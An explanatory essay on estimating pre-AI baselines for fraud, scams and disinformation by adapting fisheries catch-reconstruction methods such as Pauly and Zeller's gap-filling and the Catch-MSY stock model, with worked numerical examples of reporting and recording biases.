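# Reconstructing pre-AI baselines for fraud, scams and disinformation from archival records

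## Why memory makes a poor baseline

A baseline is the level or trend of a harm in a specified earlier period, against which people judge later figures. Anyone who says that artificial intelligence has increased fraud, scams or disinformation relies on a baseline, even if only implicitly, because they are comparing the present with a time when few people had the tools. This pre-AI period conventionally ends in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, the chatbot that brought generative AI (software that produces text, images, audio or video on request) into general use.

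Police forces, consumer agencies, pollsters and website operators kept their pre-AI records for their own purposes rather than for comparison with later years, and they changed their methods over time. Archival reconstruction is an attempt to estimate past levels from the records that survive, filling gaps by stated rules and giving a margin of uncertainty. Fisheries scientists have used it for decades to learn how far fish stocks had fallen, because they had no survey of the sea from before industrial fishing.

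Even the present level of fraud is hard to measure. Fortune's *What a fool I was* (2026), an Associated Press investigation, gives $15.9 billion in reported scam losses alongside estimates upwards of $500 billion a year, more than thirty times as much. If experts can disagree that widely about the present, a general impression of fraud in 2019 is a weak starting point.

### The shifting baseline

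In *Anecdotes and the shifting baseline syndrome of fisheries* (1995), the standard account of how such impressions go wrong, Daniel Pauly argued that each generation of fisheries scientists takes the stocks at the start of its own career as normal and measures later change from there. The stocks have shrunk by the time the next generation arrives, and that generation takes the smaller stocks as normal. Pauly called this the shifting baseline syndrome. Suppose a stock loses 30% of its fish during each of three successive careers. Each scientist can truthfully report a loss of 30%, yet the stock has fallen by about two thirds overall.

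*The shifting baseline syndrome as a connective concept* (Alleway, Klein and colleagues, 2023) cites an early observation of something like this syndrome. In 1903, H. C. Dannevig, an Australian fisheries superintendent, reported what fishers said when asked whether Murray cod were as plentiful as ever or getting scarcer. Opinion changed gradually and evenly from the younger men to the older, and Dannevig took this gradient as evidence of where the stock was heading.

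Pauly's essay argues for making more use of anecdotes, although its title sometimes leads readers to take it for an attack on them. Pauly complained that fisheries science had no formal way of using early accounts of large catches, whereas astronomers and oceanographers routinely used very old observations. Pauly's favourite example came from a colleague's grandfather, who fished for mackerel in the 1920s in the Kattegat, the strait between Denmark and Sweden, and was annoyed by the bluefin tuna that kept getting tangled in the nets and had no market. Pauly considered this as factual as a temperature reading. It doesn't show how many tuna there were, but it does rule out a baseline of zero. More than twenty years later, in Oceana's *Daniel Pauly and George Monbiot in conversation about "shifting baselines syndrome"*, Pauly was still insisting that "anecdotes are important" and that many fisheries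 scientists dismiss past information as anecdotal.

An account with a date and a place is data, though limited. Problems arise when people use their undated sense of what is normal as a baseline.

The syndrome is well known, but its prevalence is less certain. Alleway and colleagues count 1,560 citations of Pauly's one-page paper, but they say that empirical evidence of systematic, unnoticed shifts is scarce. *Shifting baseline syndrome in the fishing community of Barcelona* (Zelli, Legatelois and colleagues, 2025) compared fishers' accounts of how the abundance of six commercial species had changed with scientific stock assessments, and found no significant difference. This is good evidence that fishers can track changes they have witnessed, but it has less bearing on changes that happened before they started fishing.

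Memory can also err the other way. Alleway and colleagues warn of "nostalgic pasts", in which the shock of recent change leads people to imagine a purer past than ever existed. Many people, for example, will remember the internet of 2015 as a place where they could trust a photograph. If memory always erred in the same direction, researchers could roughly correct for it, but it can err in either, and nobody can tell which from the memory alone.

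Records can correct a poor baseline. For snapper off eastern Australia, researchers reconstructed catches for up to 60 years before the official stock assessment began, and the assessors moved the start of their model back.

### Two errors that pull in opposite directions

A baseline set too late hides past decline in fish stocks, but in fraud it usually hides past growth. In a hypothetical country, the true number of frauds doubles between 2012 and 2021, then rises another 10% by 2025. An analyst who starts counting in 2021 finds growth of 10%, but the growth since 2012 is 120%. Frauds rose by about 8% a year before 2021 and by less than 3% a year afterwards, so the new AI tools arrived during a slowdown. The analyst cannot see this slowdown in the short series, and may well attribute the last part of an older trend to AI.

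Better recording has the reverse effect, making the records show growth that never happened. When an agency puts its complaint form online, merges its database with another agency's, or widens the definition of a category, the count goes up even if no more people have lost money. Fisheries scientists call this false growth presentist bias. It occurs when recording improves and nobody corrects the old figures to match.

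To see how large the effect can be, it helps to split up the recorded count, which is the number of cases that appear in a database, as distinct from the number that happened:

recorded count = true cases × reporting rate × recording coverage

The reporting rate is the share of victims who report to any body that keeps records. Recording coverage is the share of those reports that reach the database in question and end up under the right category. The split matters because the two can fail separately. *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024) gives an example from Kensington, where police tended to reject complaints from white working-class residents, while people in racially mixed communities were less willing to complain in the first place. Both groups are missing from the police figures, for different reasons, and a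 reform that fixed one problem would leave the other alone. (The study itself then folds the two into a single rate, since local police forces can almost never supply the information to separate them. Fraud researchers will often be in the same position.)

Now put some numbers in. These are invented too, but none of the changes is outlandish.

| | Earlier year | Later year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
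| True cases | 100,000 | 110,000 | +10% |
| Reporting rate | 5% | 7% | +40% |
| Reports made | 5,000 | 7,700 | +54% |
| Recording coverage | 60% | 69% | +15% |
| Recorded count | 3,000 | 5,313 | +77% |

The changes multiply to give 1.10 × 1.40 × 1.15, or about 1.77, so a real increase of 10% appears in the database as an increase of 77%. If the true number of cases had not changed, the recorded count would still have risen by 61%. Most of that inflation comes from the reporting rate, which rose by only two percentage points. Because only one victim in twenty reported to begin with, those two points were a 40% increase in reporting.

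If the reporting rate and the coverage in this equation stay constant, they cancel out of any comparison between years, and the recorded count follows the true trend exactly, even if it captures only 3% of cases. Under-reporting ruins estimates of the level, but it ruins estimates of the trend only if the degree of under-reporting changes.

Victims' willingness to report crime can change, even for crimes much easier to define than fraud. *Surveying Residential Burglaries* (Brame, Turner and Paternoster, 2012) begins with a newspaper story from Charlotte, North Carolina, in which the police chief credited officers' watchfulness for a 7.1% drop in crime from the previous year. The comparison works only if victims were just as ready to call the police in both years, but in national survey data the share of household burglaries that victims reported fell from 59% in 2010 to 52% in 2011. Over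 the same two years, Charlotte's count of residential burglaries fell 13%, from 7,305 to 6,352. Dividing each count by that year's national reporting rate gives roughly 12,400 burglaries in the first year and 12,200 in the second, almost no change. Charlotte's residents may not have behaved like the national sample, and the survey rates have a margin of error of about 3.5 points either way. But nobody could have told from the police figures alone whether burglaries had fallen or victims were reporting fewer of them.

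Starting the baseline late hides real growth, while better recording adds false growth. There is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel. One depends on when the analyst began and the other on what the record-keepers did, so each needs its own correction.

### Level, rise and cause

Press reports on AI and fraud tend to combine three claims: that the harm stood at a certain level, that it has risen, and that AI caused the rise. The Baltimore Focal's *Maryland Cybercrime Losses Surge Past $390 Million as AI-Powered Scams Spread* (2026) says in one sentence that Marylanders reported losing over $390 million in 2025, that this was 62% more than the year before, and that "AI-fueled fraud and investment schemes" drove the increase.

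Each claim needs different evidence. The $390 million is a level of reported losses, so it needs no baseline. The 62% increase does need one, and treating it as a rise in harm also requires knowing whether reporting and coverage held steady from 2024 to 2025. Dollar totals are harder to interpret because the average loss per case can change too, and a handful of very large thefts can move a state's total. To say that AI drove the increase, one also needs an estimate of the losses expected without AI, because even a perfectly measured 62% rise would be compatible with AI having caused all of it or none.

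Sometimes the baseline is missing altogether. Chowdhury's *AI investment scams cost Americans $632 million* (2026) opens by calling AI-powered fraud in the United States "escalating rapidly", but supports this with a loss figure for 2025 alone, which cannot show escalation. An earlier figure would have been hard to find in the best-known American source, because the FBI first broke out AI-related complaints in its report for 2025 (KTVU, *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time*, 2026). That report counted 22,364 such complaints, with losses of $893 million out of nearly $21 billion for all cyber-enabled crime. In the equation, published coverage of this category rose from zero in one step, so a growth rate cannot be calculated.

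The category also depends on what victims believe. PYMNTS's *FBI Flags $893 Million in AI-Driven Scams* describes the category as complaints that referred to artificial intelligence. It therefore misses victims who never realised that the voice on the phone was synthetic and includes those who wrongly suspected a chatbot. As public awareness of AI grows, such complaints could increase even if criminals' methods stay the same.

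### Where the pre-AI period ends

November 2022 is a sensible default cutoff, but other dates are possible. Deepfakes, videos in which software puts one person's face on another's body, appeared five years earlier. Anderson, an electrical engineer at Stanford University, dates the Reddit forum where they spread to 2 November 2017. According to VICE's *Deepfakes Were Created As a Way to Own Women's Bodies*, members of such forums had an easy-to-use application for making deepfakes by mid-January 2018.

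The Wall Street Journal's *Fraudsters Used AI to Mimic CEO's Voice in Unusual Cybercrime Case* (2019) describes a call to the head of a British energy firm that March. The caller sounded like the chief executive of the firm's German parent company and wanted €220,000 sent to a Hungarian supplier within the hour. Gizmodo reports that the victim recognised the slight German accent and the "melody" of the voice, and made the transfer. The account comes from the firm's insurer, Euler Hermes, which had reportedly not seen such a case before.

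How much this matters depends on what is being counted. A theft of €220,000 makes no noticeable difference to a national fraud total in the billions, so a baseline ending in November 2022 can include it. For voice-clone fraud, however, a pre-AI baseline with that cut-off already contains AI. An earlier date avoids this problem, but a baseline ending in 2017 leaves a five-year gap before ChatGPT. That gap includes a pandemic that pushed much of daily life online, and the effects of everything that changed fraud in those years get mixed up with the effect of AI. The reasonable course is to match the date to the tool (for example, 2017 for face-swapped video and 2022 for fluent text written to order) and then repeat the comparison with another date, because a rise that appears with only one cut-off is suspect.

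### What the Carnegie paper asks for

*Measuring Changes Caused by Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Lai, Nimmo and colleagues, 2025), from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank in Washington, gives the fullest account of what such measurement requires. It reviews 86 articles and reports from 2019 to 2024 on the harms of generative AI to the information environment. Only nine claimed to measure any impact, and all nine were one-off surveys or laboratory experiments that tested, for instance, whether people could tell AI-generated content from human work. The rest mainly discussed projected risks.

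The paper draws four questions that a serious study has to answer from a workshop with sixteen investigators and researchers. How will the study reliably detect that someone used generative AI? What is the baseline? Is the system fairly closed, like a hospital or a court, or sprawling, like a democracy? What else influences the outcome, and how will the study account for it? Detection was essential in six of the seven scenarios the participants worked through, but the accuracy of existing detection methods is in dispute.

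Lai and colleagues think scams are among the easier cases for establishing a baseline. Fraud is illegal and costs people money, so authorities were tracking it before generative AI arrived, and researchers can compare later losses with the ones reported then. They also suggest isolating cases in which criminals faked the image or voice of someone the target knew, since the victim can usually find out afterwards whether the call was real. This approach is reasonable, but as with any recorded figure, the comparison is only as good as the evidence that reporting and coverage did not change, and the paper does not address that problem for fraud.

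A baseline for disinformation is harder to reconstruct because there is no old data series to correct. Most work on known influence operations (organised, covert campaigns to sway opinion) consists of separate case studies that nobody compiled to a common standard. Lai and colleagues therefore call for studies that pool the cases and follow them over time. Some questions need more than one baseline. Testing whether fabricated research papers are eroding trust in science would require both the earlier rate of unreliable papers and the earlier state of public opinion. Retraction databases could supply part of that rate, but researchers would have to ask editors and reviewers about the papers they rejected before publication.

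## How fisheries scientists fill gaps in catch records

The only worldwide record of fish catches comes from figures that governments send each year to the United Nations Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO). The record goes back to 1950 and covers landings, the fish that crews bring ashore. It leaves out discards, the unwanted fish that crews throw back, mostly dead, and misses much of the catch from subsistence, recreational and illegal fishing. The FAO acknowledges these gaps, but for decades nobody had worked out how much fish was missing worldwide.

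*Catch reconstructions reveal that global marine fisheries catches are higher than reported* (Pauly and Zeller, 2016) describes a method for filling gaps in catch records. Pauly and Zeller's project, the Sea Around Us at the University of British Columbia, had spent about ten years reconstructing the catches of the world's maritime countries from 1950 to 2010, using an average of around 35 publications per reconstruction. The method has two principles and seven steps, and most arguments about it concern a particular step.

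### A blank is not a zero

Pauly and Zeller's first principle is never to leave a known fishery's catch blank. If no official has ever counted a country's reef catch and someone enters "no data" in the table, the blank counts as zero when the column is added up, and zero is a bad estimate for a fishery that exists. The second principle is to fill the blank with the best available estimate, one that is cautious but better than zero.

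They think such an estimate is possible because fishing throws a "shadow" on the society around it, such as the fuel that boats burn and the fish that people eat. If an island has 200 boats of one kind, and similar boats elsewhere each land about five tonnes a year, the island's fleet probably lands about 1,000 tonnes a year. In the slides for a 2019 talk, *The unseen cost of shifting baselines*, Pauly lists "But there are no data" as a fallacy. The 2016 paper gives some grounds for this, because the team found hundreds of articles with usable catch information, even for remote islands, and some governments publish more detail on their own websites than they send to the FAO.

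The FBI's lack of an AI category before 2025 does not mean there was no AI-enabled fraud. But a missing entry should be treated as unknown rather than zero only where there is independent reason to think the activity existed. In fisheries, boats on the beach provide that reason even when no catch was recorded. For a type of fraud that may not have existed in 2015, zero could be the right entry.

### From the official series to anchor points

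The first step is to gather the official figures, both the FAO's and the country's own, and compare them by area, species and year. Borders have moved and colonies have become states, so Pauly and Zeller treat every country that existed in 2010 as if it had existed since 1950. Each series then covers the same stretch of sea throughout. In fraud, the equivalent is the annual counts that police forces and complaint agencies published, sorted by place and type of offence.

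Pauly and Zeller next look for catches that those figures leave out. They divide fishing into industrial, artisanal (small boats that sell their catch), subsistence and recreational sectors, and look for signs that one is missing. If women gather cockles on an estuary and the national statistics contain no cockles, the statistics have missed a fishery. The same is true if a Pacific island state reports no reef fish, or if a Persian Gulf country's list of fishing gear omits the weirs along its shore. A fraud researcher would likewise look for victims missing from the complaint figures, such as people who told only their bank.

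Researchers can find a gap in catch records where none exists. Sustainable Fisheries UW's *Do "Catch Reconstructions" really Implicate Overfishing?* collects responses to the paper from five scientists. One of them, Martin Pastoors, who works for an association of trawler owners, objected that the Dutch reconstruction had treated "unallocated" catch as unreported fish. Pastoors wrote that these entries often reflect different ways of converting the weight of dead fish to live weight. If so, the team had counted a bookkeeping adjustment as missing fish. Pastoors's employer has an interest in the matter, but the objection is specific enough that someone who knows the Dutch records could check it.

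In the third step, the team looks for other sources for the missing data. For the 1950s and 1960s they used colonial archives in London and Aix-en-Provence, and for subsistence fishing they sometimes used household and nutrition surveys. They also went back to the original national data, which often have more detail than the FAO's version. One reason is that the FAO sends officials a form with the previous years' figures already filled in. Officials tend to fit the new year's catch into the same categories, even when those are decades old, as the team discovered in Bermuda. For fraud, the alternative sources would include bank reimbursement records, court files and victimisation surveys, which ask a sample of people whether they were victims.

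These sources mostly provide anchor points. An anchor point is a catch estimate for one sector, usually in a single year and often for only part of the coast. The fourth step is to scale it up to the whole country. If a study found that 500 fishers in one district landed two tonnes each, and the country had 10,000 such fishers, the national estimate would be 20,000 tonnes. Depending on local conditions, Pauly and Zeller scale by the number of fishers, population density or the area of shallow sea. Researchers may well have picked a district because its fishing was exceptionally good, so the team say they scale up "very conservatively", though there is no formula for how conservative to be. A fraud survey of one region in one year could also serve as an anchor point, but scaling it up could similarly inflate the national estimate if the researchers chose the region for its fraud problem.

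### Between and beyond the anchor points

The fifth step fills in the years between anchor points. For commercial fishing, Pauly and Zeller generally draw a straight line between the known catches. For subsistence and recreational fishing, they interpolate the catch per person and multiply it by the population. The two methods can give different estimates. On a hypothetical island, 20,000 people caught 1,000 tonnes in 1960 (50 kg each) and 40,000 people caught 1,200 tonnes in 1980 (30 kg each). A straight line gives 1,100 tonnes for 1970. If 25,000 people lived there in 1970, interpolating the catch per person gives 40 kg each, or 1,000 tonnes in total.

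Both methods assume that people who were fishing in 1960 and in 1980 were probably fishing in 1970 as well. Pauly and Zeller defend this assumption by arguing that fishing effort is hard to reduce quickly. They make exceptions for hurricanes, tsunamis and wars, which they mark with a temporary change in the series. They also test official figures by checking whether such changes appear. When Indonesia banned trawling in the west of the country in 1980, the official catch there hardly changed, which they take as a sign that the statistics had little to do with what fishers were catching.

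Interpolation makes the reconstructed series for small-scale fishing smoother than those for industrial fishing, where annual records exist. Real small-scale catches probably varied more than the reconstructed series show. This makes the normal range look too narrow, so a later jump could appear to lie outside it when it doesn't.

The 2016 paper describes this step as interpolation, but Pauly's slides add "and (cautiously) extrapolate". Extrapolation is weaker because it has an anchor point at only one end. Pastoors complained that the team had extended the doubtful Dutch figures back over 1950 to 1990, which is most of the series. An error in the later data would then affect four decades for which there was no evidence.

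For fraud, the equivalent would be to assume that the share of people defrauded changed steadily between two survey years, with the pandemic marked as a disturbance. The analogy is weakest here because a fishing fleet takes years to build and is hard to retire, whereas a gang with a list of phone numbers can start, stop or change its story in a week.

### Adding up, and the case of China

The sixth step combines the estimates with the official series:

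total catch = reported catch + missing components

For fraud, this would mean adding estimated unreported cases to the recorded count, after removing cases that two agencies had both recorded.

Reconstruction usually raises the total catch, but China is the best-documented exception. Its government reported more fish from its own waters in the Northwest Pacific than its boats had caught there, so the reconstruction lowered that figure. The government also underreported the catch of its distant-water boats, which fished off more than 90 countries in the 2000s, so the reconstruction raised that figure. The two errors offset each other in the official record, so a single correction factor for China would have been wrong for both fleets. That reconstruction can lower official figures as well as raise them is some reassurance that it isn't just a way of inflating numbers.

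A published total is convincing only if it is well documented. David Agnew of the Marine Stewardship Council, which certifies sustainable fisheries, thought the paper's broad conclusions were probably right. But he could not find a source for about 100,000 tonnes of "unreported" catch in the part of the Antarctic he knew well. The body that manages those waters already reports illegal catches and discards, so these could not explain the figure.

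### What the uncertainty scores measure

Pauly and Zeller added a seventh step because catch figures rarely come with a margin of error. The people who made each reconstruction score their own work, sector by sector, for 1950–1969, 1970–1989 and 1990–2010. The possible scores are very low, low, high and very high, with "medium" deliberately left out because it would let scorers avoid choosing. Each score corresponds to a percentage range, and the weighted average of these ranges gives the uncertainty band around the global total.

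This band is based on scores that reflect people's opinions of their sources, and two experts could reasonably disagree about those scores. That makes it different from the confidence interval of an opinion poll, although the two look alike on a graph. A poll's interval describes how far the result might move if someone drew another sample in the same way. Statisticians calculate it from the sample size and the spread of the answers, so any two of them with the same data will get the same interval.

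Catch records consistently leave things out, so Pauly and Zeller argue that sampling error is the wrong thing to worry about. A kitchen scale that always reads 200 grams too low has the same kind of fault, and repeated weighing won't reveal it because the readings will barely differ. The scoring borrows from the way the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change grades its findings, where experts also have to state their confidence without a sample to calculate it from. That precedent is a fair defence of using judgement, but it doesn't show how often the true catch falls inside the band, and people who grade their own work may score it too generously.

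Ray Hilborn, a fisheries scientist at the University of Washington, doubted that the estimates could be reliable at all. He wrote that specialists can spend months reconstructing the catch of one American stock and still not trust the result, so a consultant could hardly cover every fishery in a country in about the same time. This objection is stronger for any one country's figure than for the global total, where some of the errors will cancel, though not those that come from a shared assumption such as continuity. A fraud baseline could carry a similar grade for each type of fraud and each period, preferably from someone who did not work on the estimate.

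### A higher peak and a steeper fall

According to the official figures, the world's catch peaked at 86 million tonnes in 1996 and fell to about 77 million by 2010. The reconstructed catch also peaked in 1996, at 130 million tonnes, but fell much faster afterwards. Pauly and Zeller fitted a trend line to each series and found that both grew more slowly after 1967 and declined after 1996.

| Average change per year (million tonnes) | Reported | Reconstructed | Reconstructed ÷ reported |
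|---|---|---|---|
| 1950–1967 | +1.88 | +2.82 | 1.5 |
| 1967–1996 | +1.30 | +1.86 | 1.4 |
| 1996–2010 | −0.38 | −1.22 | 3.2 |

Michel Kaiser, a marine ecologist at Bangor University, thought the reconstructed catch curve changed little because it was the official one "just shifted up the y axis". That is nearly right for the years up to 1996, when the reconstructed catch grew about one and a half times as fast as the reported catch, as one would expect if the official record had consistently included two thirds of the fish. After 1996, the same ratio would turn the reported decline of 0.38 million tonnes into 0.57 million, but the reconstructed decline was more than twice that.

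The reported share of the reconstructed catch rose from 66% in 1996 to about 70% in 2010, so coverage must have changed. The 2010 share is based on a total of roughly 110 million tonnes, the sum of the paper's figures for the separate sectors and discards. Some of the shift came from countries counting more of their small-scale catch. Another part came from discards, which had never been in the official figures and which shrank by about 5 million tonnes over the period, according to Karl-Michael Werner of the University of Bergen. Werner pointed out that less waste is good news and should not count as evidence of overfishing.

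Werner also suspected that Pauly and Zeller had picked a high year and a low year to produce a steep line. They hadn't simply joined the two, because doing that with the official figures would give a fall of 0.64 million tonnes a year, not 0.38. Still, a trend that begins at the highest point in the series is likely to slope downwards. Werner's better argument was that Peruvian anchoveta and Alaska pollock accounted for about 10 million tonnes of the decline, almost half of it. Peru sets quotas for its anchoveta, so part of the fall was deliberate. Pauly and Zeller had tested for this by leaving out the United States, northwestern Europe, Australia and New Zealand, where quotas are common, and still found a decline of 1.01 million tonnes a year, but that test included Peru.

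Reconstructed catches alone cannot show how many fish remain in the sea. Hilborn noted that catches had held up in the Mediterranean, where many stocks are overfished, and had dropped in the Northeast Pacific, where stocks are abundant. Estimating the state of a stock from catches requires a separate model, with its own estimate of the unfished stock.

### Presentist bias in Mozambique

Better record-keeping helped to make the official curve look flat, an effect known as presentist bias. Pauly told Oceana that the team had been unaware of this bias until the reconstruction work revealed it. A separate paper, Zeller and Pauly's *The ‘presentist bias’ in time-series data* (2018), covers the bias using Mozambique and Tanzania as examples.

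Officials in Mozambique reported that small-scale catches grew by 800% between 2003 and 2004. Zeller, quoted in Saving Seafood (2018), explained that a new reporting scheme had started to count subsistence and artisanal fishers who had been there all along and had caught "a very similar amount of fish" in the years before. Jacquet, Fox and colleagues (2010) estimated in *Few data but many fish* that Mozambique's total marine catch from 1950 to 2005 was 6.2 times what it had reported to the FAO. The ratio for Tanzania was 1.7, partly because the national figures left out Zanzibar until 2000. Zanzibar kept its own statistics, but they never reached the FAO.

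A ninefold jump is easy to recognize as suspicious, but the bias does more damage in a large total, where it can hide a real decline. Suppose a country's annual industrial catch falls from 100,000 to 70,000 tonnes over ten years while its villagers catch a steady 40,000 tonnes a year. If officials start counting the villagers' catch halfway through, the reported total rises 10%, from 100,000 to 110,000 tonnes, even though the true total falls 21%, from 140,000 to 110,000.

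Zeller and Pauly's remedy is to add the newly counted fishery's catch to the earlier years. Criminologists have related methods for changes in police counting rules. The correction works only if the activity was going on before anyone counted it. Mozambique's villagers were fishing before their catch entered the records in 2004, but a new category in a fraud database may reflect a new kind of fraud. In that case, filling the earlier years with its present level would inflate the pre-AI baseline and hide real growth, which is the opposite error to presentist bias.

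### The dispute with the FAO

The FAO had described the world's catch as broadly stable since the 1990s. Pauly and Zeller thought it looked stable because the total combined figures of very different quality. Reported catches were still rising only in the Eastern Indian Ocean and the Western Central Pacific, where governments tend to exaggerate them, and this growth masked declines elsewhere. The FAO had called some of the increases "astonishing", including a 121% rise in Myanmar's reported catch over a decade.

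Pauly and Zeller criticised the FAO's 2016 report in the journal *Marine Policy*. Ye, Barange and other FAO authors replied there in 2017, defending the agency's catch statistics as "the best they can possibly be". Pauly and Zeller's rejoinder, *The best catch data that can possibly be?* (2017), quotes that phrase and adapts it for its title. In it, they stressed the importance of the FAO's data and said they did not want to replace them. They argued that catch figures, like all data, are estimates that can be refuted, and that most national series need extensive retroactive correction.

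An agency that depends on governments for its data may well publish the best official figures it can get, but those figures may not be close to the truth. Most governments estimate their catches by sampling and scaling up, much as a reconstruction does, and publish the results without a margin of error. Pauly and Zeller therefore have the stronger argument in principle. In practice, their critics are right that a reconstruction mixes records with assumptions, and that readers need to be able to separate them. Pastoors could not tell which of the Dutch figures came from documents and which from extrapolation. In a 2023 review of the database, Zeller, Palomares and Pauly even define "reconstructed" as "corrected", which is a stronger word than self-awarded scores can support. The project's Australian branch, Sea Around Us – Indian Ocean, is more careful. When it announced new estimates for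 Australia, Kenya, Tanzania and Mozambique, it warned that they might be more uncertain than the official catches.

The two sides have since moved closer to agreement. *Interannual monsoon wind variability as a key driver*, a study of East African fisheries that uses the reconstructed data, reports that the FAO has officially acknowledged that reconstructions help fill gaps in national records. The FAO's 2026 report runs to 2024, according to Mongabay's *Aquatic animal and terrestrial meat trades now almost on par* (2026), and the reconstructed series now runs to 2022. In November 2026, Sea Around Us (2026) announced that its data supply the fisheries indicator in the Environmental Performance Index, a ranking of 177 countries by Yale and Columbia universities. *The Catch and Status of Fisheries in the Central Atlantic*, a call for papers open until April 2026, invites researchers to use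 the updated series to work out how changes in data collection affected the landings that countries reported.

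## How past catches are turned into an estimate of depletion

A reconstructed catch series shows how much fish people caught, but fishery managers mostly want to know how much is left. They express this as depletion, which is the stock's current biomass (the total weight of its living fish) divided by the biomass it would have if nobody had fished it. A stock at 20% has lost four fifths of its weight, so a lower figure means a more depleted stock.

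Counting the remaining fish directly is expensive, and few countries do it. The FAO's landings database holds over 20,000 separate catch histories, while the main public collection of full stock assessments, the RAM Legacy database, has about 1,200. For the other stocks, scientists often have only the catches. They can still learn something from these through stock reduction analysis, in which they try out many possible histories of a stock, subtract the known catches year by year, and discard the histories that could not have happened. For example, a small, slow-growing stock would have run out before it could supply 10,000 tonnes a year for half a century.

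*A simple method for estimating MSY from catch and resilience* (Martell and Froese, 2012) describes a widely used version called Catch-MSY. MSY stands for maximum sustainable yield, the largest catch a stock can supply year after year without shrinking. Countries have agreed under the Law of the Sea to keep their stocks large enough to produce this yield, although the MSY of most stocks is unknown.

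### The Schaefer equation

Catch-MSY relies on a model of fish populations from 1954, named after Schaefer:

B(t+1) = B(t) + rB(t)(1 − B(t)/k) − C(t)

B(t) is the biomass at the start of year t, and C(t) is the catch during that year. The carrying capacity, k, is the biomass at which the stock would settle if nobody fished it. The maximum rate of increase, r, is the yearly growth rate of a very small stock without fishing, so r = 0.4 means growth of about 40% a year.

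The middle term, rB(t)(1 − B(t)/k), is the weight that the stock gains naturally over the year, after deaths from causes other than fishing. When the stock is small, the bracket is close to 1 and the fish multiply at nearly their maximum rate, but there are few of them. When the stock is at k, the bracket is zero and there is no net growth. The gain in tonnes is greatest at a biomass of k/2, where it is r × k/2 × 1/2, or rk/4, which is the MSY. With r = 0.4 and k = 1,000 tonnes, people could take 100 tonnes a year indefinitely from a stock of 500 tonnes.

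The equation leaves out many factors, including the fish's ages. Martell and Froese also assume that no fish migrate in or out and that r and k stay constant throughout the series.

### How Catch-MSY works

The analyst supplies the catch series and four ranges. The range for r depends on the species, from 0.015–0.1 for fish with very low resilience to 0.6–1.5 for those with high resilience. The range for k runs from the largest annual catch on record to 100 times that amount. The other two ranges are the analyst's assumptions about how depleted the stock was in the first year and how depleted it is in the last. A computer then does the following:

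1. It draws a value of r and a value of k at random from their ranges.
2. It sets the starting biomass to the assumed share of k.
3. It applies the Schaefer equation to each year's catch in turn.
4. It discards the pair if the stock dies out, exceeds k, or ends outside the assumed range of final depletion. Otherwise it keeps the pair.
5. It repeats all this many times (100,000, say) and calculates rk/4 for every pair it has kept.

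The geometric mean of these values is the estimate of MSY, and their spread gives the margin of error.

For Greenland halibut, Martell and Froese let k range from about 89,000 to 8.9 million tonnes and r from 0.05 to 0.5. The catches ruled out all but a small corner of that space. The surviving pairs gave an MSY of 24,900 tonnes, with limits of 19,800 and 31,400. This is compatible with an independent estimate of 31,023 tonnes, with limits of about 19,000 and 54,000.

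### The same catches, two histories

Suppose boats take 150 tonnes a year for three years from a previously unfished stock. Here are two pairs of r and k that the computer might draw.

| Biomass (tonnes) | r = 0.4, k = 1,000 | r = 0.2, k = 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| After one year | 850 | 1,850 |
| After two years | 751 | 1,728 |
| After three years | 676 | 1,625 |
| Final biomass as a share of k | 68% | 81% |
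| MSY (rk/4) | 100 | 100 |

Neither stock grows in the first year, because each starts at its carrying capacity. In the second year the smaller stock gains 0.4 × 850 × 0.15, or 51 tonnes, and loses 150, which leaves 751.

Both stocks survive the catches easily, and the catches give no reason to prefer one over the other, so the choice depends on the final depletion the analyst assumes. An analyst who believes the stock is now at 50–75% of k will keep the smaller stock and discard the larger one, and an analyst who believes it is at 75–95% will do the reverse. Each analyst's estimate of depletion will then match their initial belief. The MSY is 100 tonnes in both cases, so an analyst can get the MSY right while being quite wrong about how many fish there are.

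More years of catches would help. If the boats kept taking 150 tonnes a year, the smaller stock would run out in the fourteenth year, when the larger one would still be at 47% of k. An analyst who knew they were still landing 150 tonnes that year could rule out the smaller stock without assuming anything about the present. But this works only because the catch exceeds what either stock can replace. For a lightly fished stock, almost any large value of k will fit, and Martell and Froese advise against using the method.

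### Where the assumed depletion comes from

Ideally, someone who knows the fishery would estimate the final depletion. But to run their method on many stocks at once, Martell and Froese used a default rule based on the catches. They assumed that the stock was at 30–70% of k if the last year's catch was more than half of the record catch, and at 1–40% if it was half or less. The rule therefore treats a fall in catches as evidence of a fall in fish before the equation is applied.

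Catches often fall for reasons other than a shortage of fish. The trade news site Saving Seafood (2026) describes the case of American monkfish, whose catch limits depend on an incomplete federal survey and on recent landings. Landings plummeted during the pandemic because the markets had shut. When crews returned to monkfish, they faced drastic cuts to their limits because the low landings had reduced the assessment model's estimate of the stock. The article takes the fishers' side, but the mechanism is plausible. Fraud complaints can mislead in the same way, for instance if they drop because a reporting line has closed.

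Martell and Froese acknowledged that they did not propose the default values for use in serious assessments, and that the depletion levels "are assumptions about the current state of the stock".

### Lingcod in the Strait of Georgia

Their example of a stock with little data is the lingcod, a large predatory fish, in the Strait of Georgia on Canada's Pacific coast. Landing records go back to 1889, but there were no abundance data. Officials closed the commercial fishery in 1990, when they considered the stock depleted, and the recreational fishery in 2002.

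People had been fishing for lingcod commercially since about 1860, so Martell and Froese set the starting stock at 80% of its unfished size, k. They set r between 0.015 and 0.1, the range for very low resilience. For 2002 they assumed that between 1% and 25% of the unfished stock remained, "given the known depleted state of the stock".

In the resulting history, landings reached the lower limit of the MSY estimate in the 1900s and passed the central estimate in the 1910s. They were above the upper limit between 1920 and 1960, then declined. Martell and Froese concluded that this long period of excessive catches caused the depletion in 1990.

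This analysis assumed that the lingcod were depleted, so their depletion isn't one of its findings. The method adds an estimate of when the depletion happened. If the stock was down to a quarter or less by 2002, and if lingcod breed as slowly as assumed, most of the damage was done decades before anyone closed the fishery. A manager who looked only at the low catches of the 1980s would have missed this.

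The conclusion about the cause is weaker. Because r and k are fixed, only fishing can reduce a stock below its carrying capacity in the model. If warmer water or more seals had killed the lingcod, the model would still have attributed the loss to fishing. The size and length of the overshoot make fishing the most likely explanation, but the model didn't test any others.

### What the tests found

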